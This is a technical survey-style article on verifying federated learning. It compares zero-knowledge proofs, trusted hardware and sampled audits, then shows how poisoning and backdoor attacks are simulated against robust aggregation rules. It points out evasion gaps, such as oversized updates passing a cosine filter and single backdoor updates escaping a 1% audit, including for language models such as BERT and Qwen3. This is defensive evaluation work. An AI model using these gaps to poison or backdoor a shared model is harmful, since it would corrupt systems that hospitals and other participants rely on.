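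Wang and colleagues also propose a blockchain version of zkFL, in which the computers that run the blockchain check the proof and the clients only read the result. They calculate that storing a 1 MB model on Ethereum costs 625 million gas, while storing a 32-byte hash costs 20,000. The fee would be much higher if a smart contract also had to check the proof, as in zkDFL. Clients must also wait until the record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. For a small network, that wait could be much longer than the check it replaces.

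### Faster provers: VerifBFL and V-FLEX

VerifBFL, a 2025 system by Bellachia and colleagues, uses a newer kind of proof called Nova. Nova folds repeated steps of a computation into one running proof, so the final check doesn't get longer as the number of steps grows. According to the survey by Rizzini and colleagues, proving the aggregation of five clients' updates took 2.2 seconds and checking it took 0.54 seconds. The test used a small image network for MNIST and an Intel Core i7-10750H laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. VerifBFL also makes clients prove their model's accuracy, which takes much more computation.

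The results don't show that VerifBFL is 400 times as fast as zkFL, because the survey doesn't give the number of parameters in VerifBFL's network, while zkFL had 32 clients and a network of 11 million parameters. The setup took 106 seconds, 48 times as long as a proof. It adds about one second per round over 100 rounds, but more than 10 seconds per round over 10 rounds.

V-FLEX (Bouamama and colleagues, 2025) combines a trusted execution environment with encryption that lets encrypted values be added without decrypting them. The ordinary part of the server does the heavy computation of adding up the encrypted updates. The protected part only computes and checks integrity tags, guards the keys and certifies that the protocol ran correctly. With 10 clients, an MNIST network and an Intel Core i5 with 8 GB of memory, the survey lists 80 ms to produce the evidence and 10 ms to check it, with 168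 KB of data. The survey counts only the overhead of verification, so the 80 ms probably excludes the encrypted addition itself.

Systems that run the whole sum inside protected hardware can handle larger models. SecureFL's time rose almost in proportion to the number of clients, from 1.7 seconds with 10 to 16.4 seconds with 100. VerifiableFL needed 5 seconds to prove the aggregation of four clients' updates to GPT-2, a language model several times the size of ResNet50. These times are low because the processor certifies which program ran and doesn't have to turn each addition into equations.

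### Checking the proof or redoing the sum

Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi note that if every client received all the updates, the clients could do the averaging themselves and would not need the server. A check that takes longer than the addition therefore needs a justification other than saving the clients computation.

Zhou's check takes less time than redoing the sum when there are many clients. Adding one client's 20,000 parameters takes about 0.28 ms at the speed of his server, while making a tag and checking the total take 17.7 ms, so the check is quicker with more than about 60 clients. With 950, redoing the sum would take 15 times as long, and each client would have to download 152 MB of other clients' updates. The true threshold is probably higher than 60, because the 0.28 ms is based on a server time of 270 ms that includes some work on tags.

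With zkFL, redoing the sum is always quicker than checking the proof. Adding 32 ResNet50 updates takes about 11 seconds at the same speed, while checking the proof takes 27 minutes. The 31 other updates would take up 2.9 GB at 4 bytes per parameter, less than a fifth of the size of the commitments that the check needs. VerifBFL's check also seems slower than the sum. Even if its network had 1.66 million parameters, like the larger of McMahan and colleagues' two networks, adding five updates would take 0.12 seconds. Having many verifiers doesn't help, because each would spend more time checking the proof than adding the updates.

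Privacy is the main reason to accept a slower check. Suppose five hospitals train a ResNet50 together. If they are willing to share their updates with each other, each can download 376 MB per round and redo the sum in under two seconds. If the updates could reveal something about patients, the hospitals need a check that doesn't require seeing each other's updates. Linear tags or VeriFL's hashes are enough if the hospitals are the only verifiers. A general proof like zkFL's would take far longer, and as designed, the server would still see every update.

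The choice of scheme also depends on whether outside auditors need to check the total. VerifyNet, VerSA and Zhou's scheme rely on secrets that only participants hold. A regulator without those secrets can't check anything, and one that has them could help the server forge a total. Anyone can check the proofs from zkFL, zkDFL and VerifBFL, but an auditor can rely on V-FLEX's evidence only if they trust the hardware.

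The hospitals could instead show the regulator their updates in confidence. Auditing 10 of 100 rounds would take 4.7 GB of ResNet50 updates and a few seconds of addition per round, but if the server had falsified five rounds, the audit would miss all five 58% of the time. Auditing every round would take 47 GB, which is manageable for five hospitals but not for thousands of phones, and the regulator would see every update. A proof that anybody can check is worth its overhead mainly when the law or the clients rule out such access, or when too many people need convincing to trust them all with the updates.

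## The measured cost of proving what a client did

Proving a training step is much harder than proving a sum, because a step takes many multiplications per parameter and repeats them for every example. Most systems therefore prove something weaker. A client can prove that its update is small, that its model scores well, or that it followed the prescribed training. A verifier can also save time by checking only a random sample of the client's data or training steps, but it will miss some cheating.

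### Limits on the size of an update

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds limits on the size of client updates to secure aggregation. Each client commits to its whole update in 32 bytes, however long the update is, then proves that its masked message contains the committed update and that the update is within the limit.

ACORN proves that an update's length is within a limit by using the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the limit is 5 and the update is (2, 3). The squares of the update's entries add up to 13, which is 12 less than 5² = 25. Since 12 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 1², the client can prove that it knows four numbers whose squares bring the total to exactly 25. For the update (5, 1), the total is already 26, so the client would need four squares that add up to −1, which is impossible.

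In modular arithmetic, adding a square can lower the total. With a modulus of 101, a cheating client whose squares sum to 26 could add 10² = 100 to get 126, which leaves a remainder of 25. The client must therefore also prove that its numbers are too small for the total to wrap around. It does this by showing that randomly weighted sums of the numbers are small, which would almost certainly fail if one of the numbers were huge.

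Bell and colleagues timed whole rounds on a laptop, using one processor thread.

| Network | Parameters | Round without proofs | Time added by a length limit | Slowdown over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 5.5 s | 5.5× |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.0 s | 21× |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 79.4 s | 4.8× |
| LSTM, Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 284.6 s | 235.3 s | 1.8× |

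The added time is about 0.29 ms per parameter for all four networks. At that rate, ResNet18, with 11.2 million parameters, would need about 54 minutes per client per round. The slowdown is a poor guide to the added time because it depends mainly on how long training takes. LeNet-5 has the largest slowdown only because its clients finish training in under a second. A Pixel 6 Pro phone took about three times as long as the laptop, so a ResNet-20 proof would take about four minutes on the phone.

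The survey by Rizzini and colleagues lists prover times of 3.9, 17.4, 75.6 and 226 seconds for these networks. The last three match the times that Bell and colleagues measured for proving a limit on each entry, which takes slightly less time than proving a limit on length. But Bell and colleagues measured 5.4 seconds for the smallest network, so the survey's 3.9 seconds looks like an error.

ACORN's proofs add about 2 KB to each upload. RoFL, an earlier scheme, sends a commitment for every entry in the update, so uploading 262,000 entries takes 51 MB, 48 times the size of the plain update. EIFFeL splits each update into secret pieces that the clients check for each other. With 100 clients and 10,000 entries, each client sends 94 MB in EIFFeL and 47 KB in ACORN.

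These timings are for ACORN-detect, a version that detects cheating but can't finish the round when it happens. *Armadillo* (2025) describes this as a lack of guaranteed output, so one malicious client could block every round. ACORN-robust can identify cheating clients and leave out their updates, but it needs more rounds of messages and 365 KB per client in the example with 10,000 entries. Bell and colleagues did not time it.

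A statistical test can also make the real limit looser than the stated one. RiseFL checks an update's length through random projections, which are sums of its entries, each multiplied by a random number. *OPFL* reproduces this rule with 1,000 projections and a chance of 1 in 2^128 of rejecting an update exactly at the limit. To reject honest updates so rarely, the test needs a wide margin, so an update about 30% longer than the limit passes roughly half the time. An evaluator should simulate attacks at that length.

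### Scores for the finished model

A size limit doesn't show that a client's model is any good. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the server trains a benchmark model on a small clean dataset and sends it to the clients. Each client proves how similar its model is to the benchmark, and only the highest-ranked clients upload their models. This saves bandwidth, but a lazy client could send back the benchmark and get a perfect similarity score. To rule this out, the design assumes that clients train honestly or that a separate proof covers their training.

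VerifBFL's clients prove that their model reaches a stated accuracy. Rizzini and colleagues report that a proof for a small MNIST network took 82 seconds to produce and 0.64 seconds to check on a laptop, after a 13-minute setup. The strength of the accuracy claim depends on the test set. With 100 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. A client that chooses the images can pick easy ones, and if the images are public, it can train on them.

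Rizzini and colleagues suggest that even a proof of accuracy prevents free-riding, because it shows that the client did some meaningful computation. That seems doubtful after the first few rounds. If the shared model already reaches 90% accuracy, a client can return it almost unchanged and prove 90% without any training. To prevent this, the required accuracy would have to exceed the current model's, and honest clients with difficult data might then fail.

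George and colleagues use a similar claim in PoCoFL, where each client proves that its model's loss on data it has committed to is below a threshold. The proof took 80 seconds to produce and 0.9 seconds to check, and the evidence takes up 42 KB. The tests ran on a cloud server with 32 virtual processors and 248 GB of memory, much more than most clients have.

The proof also covered only four images, although clients in the accuracy experiments trained on six images per round and held 600 in total. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of images, a proof covering all 600 would take more than three hours.

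More demanding rules took longer to prove. Proving that learning a new task had not harmed earlier ones too much took 542 seconds, and proving that a shared update came from a client's personalised model took 640 seconds. Each proof needed about 2.2 MB of evidence. Encrypting an update and proving that its length was within a limit took 2.5 seconds with a different kind of proof. All these measurements exclude network time, and George and colleagues ran the clients one after another, so the timings don't show how long a round would last.

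### Proofs of the training itself

A proof of training expresses every step as equations, including calculating the error and adjusting the parameters. These equations can use only addition and multiplication, so other functions need a substitute. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) convert fractions to whole numbers and replace non-linear functions with Taylor expansions, which are sums of powers.

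The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is approximately 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 near zero. At z = 1, the approximation gives 0.729 and the true value is 0.731. At z = 4, it gives 0.167 instead of 0.982. A network trained with this approximation can differ from one trained with the exact sigmoid, so the accuracy baseline should use the same approximation.

Rizzini and colleagues report that proving takes this system, zkPPFL, 50 seconds for a linear regression and 90 seconds for a small neural network that classifies irises, but it is unclear how much of the training each figure covers. Proving the iris network's whole run would take 30 hours if the 90 seconds cover one of its 1,200 iterations, or 94 days if they cover one of its 90,000 separate proofs.

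Federify also proves complete training, but for a naive Bayes classifier, which learns simple statistics for each class without repeated gradient steps. Its 22 KB proof is therefore a poor guide to the cost for a neural network.

For mid-sized image networks, Rizzini and colleagues cite 2024 work by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in which proving one training step took 6 to 22 minutes. A client with 600 images and batches of 10 takes 60 steps per pass, so proving one pass would take 6 to 22 hours. Proving 100 rounds of one pass each would take 25 to 92 days. Proofs of this kind take less than a second to check, even for networks with about ten million parameters.

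Rizzini and colleagues explain that proving a training step takes about 100 times as long as proving a single prediction. They expect improvements from proof systems that run well on graphics cards and from folding, the technique behind VerifBFL's proofs. Another option is LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains only small added matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-8 LoRA update has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the calculations through the frozen layer, so proving time would fall by less than this ratio suggests.

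*OPFL* extrapolates from the published timings of ZKSL, a newer system from 2026, and estimates 12,190 seconds for 5,000 training steps on a LeNet with 61,700 parameters, or 2.4 seconds per step. Each step uses a single example, so a pass over 600 images would take about 24 minutes. That is feasible for a hospital that trains a small network overnight, but this LeNet has less than 1% as many parameters as a ResNet18.

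### Training inside protected hardware

Protected hardware does not need such equations. According to the survey, certified training of GPT-2 with the exclave-based system VerifiableFL took 866 seconds per client per round on a data-centre graphics card. Committing to the data took 0.62 seconds, proving that the update stayed within limits took 117 seconds, and tying the evidence to the round took 0.69 seconds. No zero-knowledge system in the survey proves the training of a model this large.

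The 866 seconds probably include the training itself. Rizzini and colleagues describe their figures as extra costs but also state that the times for protected hardware include running the program. The overhead would be 8% if ordinary training took 800 seconds and 117% if it took 400 seconds. An evaluator therefore needs to know how long the same training takes outside the exclave.

Sentinel trains outside the protected area and records only the main steps and variables inside it, which took 1.5 seconds for a MobileNetV3 image network. This is much faster than an exclave run, but the evidence covers only what the recorder captures. In the scheme by Li and colleagues, the server's protected area re-runs sampled epochs with help from a graphics card. Checking a client's VGG19 network took 21.4 seconds, so one server would need about 36 minutes to check 100 clients in turn.

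### Checking a sample of the data

The other way to reduce the work is to check only part of it. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this to water plants that jointly train a model to detect cyberattacks. Genuine sensor readings obey simple physical rules. For example, a tank's level changes with the water that flows in and out, and a stopped pump moves no water. The software learned nine such rules from clean records, each with a tolerance for normal noise.

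A plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows of readings with a 32-byte value. The server then sends a random number that selects 32 rows, and the plant proves that those rows belong to the committed batch and that at most one of them breaks a rule.

On an Apple M3 Pro, generating a proof took 12.0 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory, and the server checked it in 0.29 seconds. The proof is 806 bytes as text and 256 bytes in binary. Of the 9,304 equations per sampled row, 76% use hashing to show that the row and the one before it belong to the committed batch, and 11% check the readings against the rules. A proof covering 16 rows took 6.55 seconds to generate. At the same rate, a proof covering all 1,024 rows would take about six minutes and roughly 90 GB of memory.

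The chance of catching a bad batch depends on the share of bad rows and on how many bad rows the proof allows. If a share p of the rows is bad, a sample of 32 rows contains none with probability (1 − p)³² and exactly one with probability 32p(1 − p)³¹.

| Share of rows that break a rule | Rejected if no bad row is allowed | Rejected if one bad row is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39% (an honest batch) | 12% | 0.7% |
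| 1% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 81% | 48% |
| 10% | 97% | 84% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 99% |

Nijsse and colleagues allow one bad row, because with no tolerance an honest plant would fail about one round in eight. Of 19,992 random draws from honest batches, 98.5% passed. The 1.5% failure rate is higher than the table's 0.7%, presumably because some honest batches contain more bad rows than others. The sampled check also caught 99.8% of two types of fabricated batch, but these were easy to catch because more than 21% of their rows broke a rule.

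The sampled check is also weaker than the rule in the scheme's training experiments, where the server saw the whole batch and rejected it if more than 1% of the rows were bad. A batch with 2% bad rows would always fail that rule but would pass the sampled proof 87% of the time. To catch a batch with 1% bad rows with 95% probability, the server would need to sample 298 rows and reject the batch if any were bad. It would then also reject the honest batch in the table, which has 0.4% bad rows, 69% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 0.4% from 1% takes a much larger sample.

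Nijsse and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing ties the update to the committed batch, so a plant can commit genuine readings, pass the check and train on different ones. Preventing this requires proving or replaying the training. Even then, a plant could invent readings that obey the rules. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) addresses that problem by letting clients prove that their training data is authentic without revealing it.

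### Replaying training steps in private

OPFL checks training by repeating randomly chosen steps. The client commits to its training inputs before training starts, and to each gradient (the adjustments a training step calculates) before it learns which steps will be audited. For an audited step, the client splits the training input into secret pieces and gives them to a committee of verifiers. The committee repeats the step with secure multi-party computation, which lets several machines calculate on the pieces without any machine seeing the data. The client's data stays private only if not too many verifiers collude.

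Rounding differences keep the two results from matching exactly. To set its limits, OPFL measures the normal differences in 100 honest steps. For each step, it takes 21 percentiles of the differences, from the 2nd to the 98th. The limit for each percentile is its largest value in the 100 steps, multiplied by a safety factor of 3 or 4. OPFL does this for absolute and relative differences and adds a limit on the largest single difference, for 43 limits in total.

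Suppose the honest differences in a gradient of five numbers are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.010, and the safety factor is 3. The limits are then 0.006 for the median difference and 0.03 for the largest. If a cheating client changes all five numbers by 0.02, the median exceeds its limit and the audit fails. If it changes only one number by 0.02, the audit passes. Checking many percentiles limits both how far the client can move the numbers and how many it can move.

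*OPFL* tests this check on LeNet and two language models, BERT and Qwen3. For each model, the test covers 2,000 training steps and attacks a random 20%. The attacks replay old gradients, reverse the gradient's sign, use wrong labels or enlarge the gradient up to tenfold. The check rejected all of the attacked steps and none of the honest ones. It can detect wrong labels only because the client committed to the right ones.

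In a harder test, the attacker knows all the limits and searches for the most harmful change that would pass. An attack succeeds if the update passes and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Without any check, the strongest attack succeeded in all 200 cases for LeNet, in 90% for BERT and in 35% for Qwen3. With OPFL, it never succeeded. Zero successes in 200 cases means the true rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The attacker also failed when it changed only 1% or 10% of LeNet's numbers.

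The limits are reliable only if they are calibrated on enough honest steps. With only 20 calibration steps, the check rejected 2.3% of honest BERT steps on inputs of the same length and 32% on inputs twice as long. With 50 steps, it still rejected 4.1% on the longer inputs. With 100 steps, it rejected none, even on a different dataset or graphics card. An evaluator should therefore calibrate on one kind of data and measure false rejections on another.

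### What a 1% audit catches

All these attack tests assume that the committee audits every step, but in practice OPFL audits a small share of steps to save time. If the committee audits each step with probability p, it catches at least one of k cheated steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The times below are for 5,000 steps of the 61,700-parameter LeNet.

| Share of steps replayed | Replay time | 1 cheat caught | At least 1 of 10 cheats caught | At least 1 of 100 cheats caught |
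|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,920 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 192 s | 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 96 s | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 19.5 s | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Auditing 1% of the steps makes the check 98.6 times as fast, almost exactly the hundredfold speedup expected from doing a hundredth of the work. The result adds little to that arithmetic because the timings leave out communication, commitments, calibration and initial setup. The committee also has to check every gradient against its commitment, including those it doesn't audit. If that took 0.1 seconds per gradient, a full audit would take 2,420 seconds in total and a 1% audit about 520 seconds, making the 1% audit less than five times as fast.

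The cost estimate also uses a smaller model than the 431,000-parameter LeNet in the attack tests. *OPFL* gives no replay times for BERT or Qwen3. It acknowledges that its estimated 625-fold speedup over ZKSL compares results from different hardware.

A 1% audit rate is better at catching clients that skip work than clients that sabotage the model. A client has to skip many rounds to save much electricity, so the committee will probably catch it. A client planting a backdoor may need only one harmful update, which has a 99% chance of escaping the audit. In the LeNet test above, the strongest attack would therefore succeed 99% of the time instead of 0%.

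The same problem arises when a scheme samples the entries of an update. Bell and colleagues criticise zPROBE for checking only a random subset of entries, since one or a few very large values can corrupt a model. If the server checks 1% of the entries, it misses a single bad entry 99% of the time. Sampling is safer when the size of every entry is limited first, because an attacker then has to change many entries to do much damage.

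### Whether deposits close the gap

OPFL asks each client for a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. *OPFL* works through the case of a client that skips 100 of 1,000 rounds and counts the computation it saves as one unit. It sets the deposit with the formula

$$\text{deposit} = \frac{1.1 \times \text{saving}}{P - 0.01}$$

where P is the chance of catching the client, 0.01 is the assumed chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake, and 1.1 adds a margin of 10%. The deposit comes to 1.11 units at a 10% audit rate and 1.76 units at 1%. So when the committee audits a tenth as many steps, the deposit rises by only about 60%.

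The formula seems too pessimistic for a client that skips a single round at a 1% audit rate. P is also 0.01 in this case, so the formula divides by zero and implies that no deposit is large enough. But a client that cheats once still risks a false rejection in its other 999 rounds, so its total risk is about 1.99%, compared with 1% for an honest client. With this added risk of 0.99 percentage points, a deposit of about 1.11 units would be enough to deter a client from skipping a round to save 0.01. A deposit of 1.76 units therefore deters both occasional and frequent skipping.

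Sabotage is much harder to deter, because the attacker's gain doesn't depend on saved computation. If one harmful update is worth $10,000 to a competitor, the deposit at a 1% audit rate would have to exceed $10,000 / 0.0099, or about $1 million. Every honest hospital would have to deposit the same amount, and a 1% chance of losing it by mistake would mean an expected loss of about $10,000. At a 10% audit rate, the deposit would still be about $100,000.

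The tests also cannot confirm that the risk of a mistake is as low as the assumed 1%. No honest step failed among the 1,600 tested per model, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.19% per audit. At a 1% audit rate, a client faces about 10 audits in 1,000 rounds, and its risk of losing the deposit by mistake could be as high as 1.9%. At a 10% audit rate, it faces about 100 audits, and the risk could reach 17%. An evaluator should test more honest steps before setting a deposit, because the extra testing is a small burden compared with wrongly penalising a hospital.

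For a small model, the committee could audit every step. Replaying all 5,000 LeNet steps took 32 minutes, or 0.38 seconds per step, on a server with four graphics cards. An ACORN length proof for a network of that size would take about 18 seconds on a laptop. Network traffic would lengthen the replay. Replay time also grows with the number of examples, while the time for the length proof depends only on the size of the update. At these speeds, replay would be faster for up to about 47 examples per update. Replaying the work of a client that trains on 600 images per round would take almost four minutes, and auditing only some of its steps could again miss a single harmful one.

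## Simulating poisoning attacks and measuring the damage

A random audit will usually miss a single harmful update, and even a full proof of training doesn't catch a client that trained correctly on bad data. Some systems therefore replace FedAvg with a combining rule that limits how far a few clients can move the model. Cryptography can show that the server applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule works, so evaluators simulate attackers and measure the damage.

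Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Mechanism for Reliable Federated Learning*, ran early simulations of poisoning attacks. Their server gives each mobile device a reputation score and gives priority to devices with high scores. It calculates the scores with subjective logic, a method that separates evidence for trust, evidence against it and lack of evidence. A blockchain stores the scores, and the server offers contracts that reward reputable devices that have good data.

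According to Zhang and Yu, Kang and colleagues varied the quality of the local data, the number of attackers and the intensity of the attacks in both their 2019 work and a 2020 follow-up. Later researchers kept this basic design but added attacks that are harder to detect. The survey *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) reports that the 2019 tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are easy to classify. A test of a reputation system should also include attackers who behave well for many rounds before they attack, because a score based on past behaviour is weakest against them.

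### Setting up the attack grid

An evaluator first chooses the simulated attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants the model to make more mistakes of any kind. A targeted attacker wants to cause one chosen error while keeping the model's other outputs normal, so that nobody notices. For example, the attacker might plant a backdoor that makes the model label any medical scan with a certain mark as healthy.

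The damage an attack does also depends on what the attackers know. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, attackers can share information with each other but can't see honest clients' updates, so most of the simulated attacks use the attackers' own updates to estimate what a normal one looks like. With 20 clients, that estimate draws on two attackers' updates when the attacker fraction is 10% and on eight when it is 40%. Raising the fraction therefore gives the attackers better information as well as more influence.

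These are the attacks that recur in recent evaluations, described by what each one tests.

| Attack | What the attackers send | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Updates from ordinary training on wrong labels | Damage from bad data alone, without tampering with the software |
| LIE ("a little is enough") | Updates with a small shared shift inside the normal spread | Whether a search for outliers misses modest errors that add up |
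| STATOPT | Updates that push steadily against honest learning | Resistance to constant pressure in one direction |
| Mimic | Copies of one honest client's update | Whether one client can gain too much weight |
| Min-Max | Updates as harmful as possible without being unusually far from any other | Distance-based defences at their limit |
| Min-Sum | The same, with a limit on the total distance to the others | Distance-based defences under a different limit |
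| Backdoor | Updates that add a hidden response to a trigger | Whether the defence stops damage that accuracy doesn't show |

A grid of four attacker fractions from 10% to 40%, three attack intensities and six attacks has 72 cells, and a baseline without attackers makes 73. With five seeds per cell, testing one combining rule takes 365 training runs, and comparing seven rules takes 2,555. This is probably why researchers often leave out one of the dimensions.

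Leaving out attack intensity is risky because a stronger attack isn't always more harmful. Suppose attackers flip all their labels. The filter rejects all their updates, and accuracy falls by 0.5 points because the model loses their data. If they flip only 30% of their labels, the filter may accept their updates, and accuracy may fall by four points. Testing only at full intensity would make the defence look much better than it is.

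*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* varies the fraction of attackers but tests LIE and STATOPT at only one intensity each. Min-Max and Min-Sum search for the strongest setting within their limits, so they don't need a separate intensity sweep. Label flipping does need one, since the share of flipped labels is the easiest intensity to vary.

### Four measurements for every cell

Final accuracy is the model's test accuracy after the last round. Accuracy degradation is the accuracy of a run without attackers minus the final accuracy under attack. If FedAvg reaches 83.1% without attackers and the defended system reaches 80.4% under attack, the degradation is 2.7 points.

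Backdoor attacks need a separate measure, the attack success rate, because they can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker wants the model to label every image with a trigger as class 7. The evaluator adds the trigger to the 9,000 images from other classes. If the model labels 8,550 of them as class 7, the attack success rate is 95%, although accuracy on the untouched images may have fallen by only 0.2 points. The evaluator should also run the triggered images through a model trained without attackers. If that model labels 2% of them as class 7, the attack accounts for the other 93 points.

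Detection accuracy is the share of clients that the defence classifies correctly. With 12 attackers among 30 clients, a filter that rejects eight attackers and two honest clients classifies 24 correctly, or 80%. A filter that rejects all the attackers and six honest clients also scores 80%. The evaluator should therefore report both the share of attackers that the filter missed (a third in the first case and none in the second) and the false rejection rate (11% and 33%).

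### Robust rules and why they are hard to prove

If five clients send the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100 for one parameter, the value of 100 pulls the mean up to 22.2, far above the other four. The median is 3. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is 3.33.

Krum works on whole updates. It sums the squared distances from each update to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the assumed number of attackers, and keeps only the update with the lowest total. In the example, f is 1, so each client has two neighbours. The client with the value 2 has the lowest total (1 + 1 = 2), so Krum returns 2.

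Krum's protection weakens as the number of attackers grows. Suppose 12 of 30 clients send identical poisoned updates, and the honest updates all lie at a distance of 1 from each other. An honest update scores 16, the sum of the squared distances to its 16 nearest neighbours. A poisoned update has 11 others at distance zero, so only five honest neighbours add to its score. Krum picks a poisoned update if it lies less than about 1.8 (√(16/5)) from the honest ones. With three attackers, the limit would be about 1.04 (√(25/23)).

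Proving that the server applied any of these rules correctly takes a lot of computation. For the median, the server would have to prove for every parameter that the published value lies in the middle of the clients' hidden values. With 100,000 parameters and 30 clients, that takes roughly three million comparisons. Krum has to compare distances between all pairs of clients.

The cosine filter in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* needs only two comparisons per client. The server accepts an update if its cosine similarity to the total is at least a threshold T. For an update u, scaled to length 1, and a total s, it proves this in squared form:

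$$\langle s,u\rangle^2 \ge T^2\,\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle s,u\rangle \ge 0$$

where ⟨s,u⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖s‖ is the length of the total.

Suppose three clients send the updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.6. The updates sum to (1.2, 1.4), which has a squared length of 3.4, so the right-hand side is 0.6² × 3.4 = 1.224.

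| Update | ⟨s,u⟩ | Squared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.44 | Accept |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 3.24 | Accept |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.16 | Reject |

The second condition catches reversed updates. An update with a product of −1.8 also squares to 3.24 and would otherwise pass.

The server commits to a hidden 1 for each accepted client and a hidden 0 for each rejected one. It then proves that it multiplied every update by the right bit before adding them up. Neither the verifiers nor the clients learn which clients were rejected or how many, which makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold by trial and error. Hiding the number of accepted clients adds work, because the server must prove that it divided every parameter correctly by that number without revealing it. The server still sees all the updates.

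### Gaps in the cosine filter

The reference total includes the attackers' updates. Suppose six honest clients send (1, 0) and four attackers send (0, 1). The total is (6, 4), and the cosine similarity to it is 0.83 for the honest clients and 0.55 for the attackers. The proof benchmark's fixed threshold of 0.903 would reject all ten clients, while a threshold at the mean similarity, 0.72, would reject only the attackers. With nine honest clients and one attacker, the similarities are 0.99 and 0.11, and both thresholds would reject only the attacker.

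Similarities are usually much higher if clients send whole models instead of just their changes, because all the models share a starting point. Readers therefore need to know which one clients send to interpret a threshold. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* doesn't state which threshold its accuracy experiments used or how it was chosen. If the experimenters tuned it on the attacks they report, the results will be too optimistic.

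Cosine similarity also ignores length. The design restores each accepted update to its original length before the server averages it, and limits that length only through number ranges that prevent overflow. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and an attacker's update has length 100 and a similarity of 0.95. The attacker's update passes a threshold of 0.903, and the part of it perpendicular to the total has length 31 (100 × √(1 − 0.95²)). Averaged over 30 clients, that part moves the model by about the length of an honest update. None of the six simulated attacks exploits this gap, so an evaluator should add one that does. A proven size limit like ACORN's would close it.

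### Accuracy under six attacks

The experiments trained the three networks on FEMNIST, Synthetic and Sentiment140 under every attack in the table except backdoors, with attackers making up 10% to 40% of clients. The number of FEMNIST clients is 30 in the main text but 50 in an appendix. The comparison includes the median, Krum and four methods that try to identify malicious clients, among them FLAegis, the filter's predecessor.

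The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over attacks and attacker fractions. The missing FEMNIST figure for the median can be calculated from the median's other averages.

| Method | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 | Synthetic | Mean | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAegis | 1.15 | 1.71 | 2.61 | 1.82 | 0.42 |
| Provable cosine filter | 1.88 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 2.67 | 0.86 |
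| Median | about 3.9 | 2.13 | 2.41 | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| Krum | 3.03 | 4.73 | 4.67 | 4.14 | 1.83 |
| Lomar | 12.44 | 6.18 | 12.62 | 10.41 | 18.71 |
| M3D-FL | 28.24 | 14.73 | 15.59 | 19.52 | 12.28 |
| SafeFL | 45.27 | 6.67 | 13.68 | 21.87 | 21.86 |

The provable filter clearly outperforms Lomar, M3D-FL and SafeFL, each of which collapses under at least one attack. SafeFL's accuracy on FEMNIST, for example, falls to 7–15% under the LIE, Mimic and Min-Max attacks.

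Its lead over the median is only 0.15 points, well within the reported spread, and comes entirely from FEMNIST, since the median loses less accuracy on the other two datasets. The spread in the table is the average of the three datasets' standard deviations, so it doesn't show how uncertain the means are. A paired comparison with the same seeds in every cell would show whether the lead is real. The results support the weaker but still useful claim that a provable rule can do about as well as the median on average.

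Krum's result depends on the true number of attackers, which the experimenters supplied in every run but nobody knows in practice. Krum also keeps only one client's update, so it discards most of the data even when nobody attacks. Some of its 4.14 points may therefore be unrelated to the attacks, and a run without attackers would show how much.

An attacker will pick the most harmful attack, so the worst result matters more than the mean. The provable filter does worst against STATOPT at 40% on Synthetic, where its accuracy falls from 92% to about 80%, a drop more than four times its mean loss. The median and Krum stay between about 87% and 90% on that dataset. On Sentiment140, STATOPT at 40% lowers the filter's accuracy to about 75%, while FLAegis, SafeFL, the median and Krum remain near 79%. By worst-case accuracy, the median is the safer choice on both datasets.

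*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* attributes this last gap to the restriction to provable operations. That may be right, but the two designs also differ in how they combine the updates left after filtering. FLAegis uses a robust rule, which reduces the effect of filtering mistakes, while the tested version of the new scheme takes a plain average.

The new scheme has an optional second layer that weights each accepted client by 1/(1 − c), where c is its similarity. A client with a similarity of 0.91 gets a weight of about 11, one with 0.99 gets 100, and an attacker that reaches 0.999 gets 1,000. The layer adds little to the estimated proving time, but the accuracy experiments did not include it, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

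None of the six attacks, including label flipping with random classes, is designed to cause a specific error. The scheme's threat model includes backdoors, but the paper reports no attack success rate, so the experiments do not show whether a backdoor would get through the filter.

### Detection scores that mislead

On FEMNIST, the filter's detection accuracy is 1.0 under every attack except Min-Sum, where it is about 0.91 with 10% attackers and 0.81 with 40%. The 0.91 is only slightly better than labeling every client honest, which would be 90% accurate with three attackers among 30 clients.

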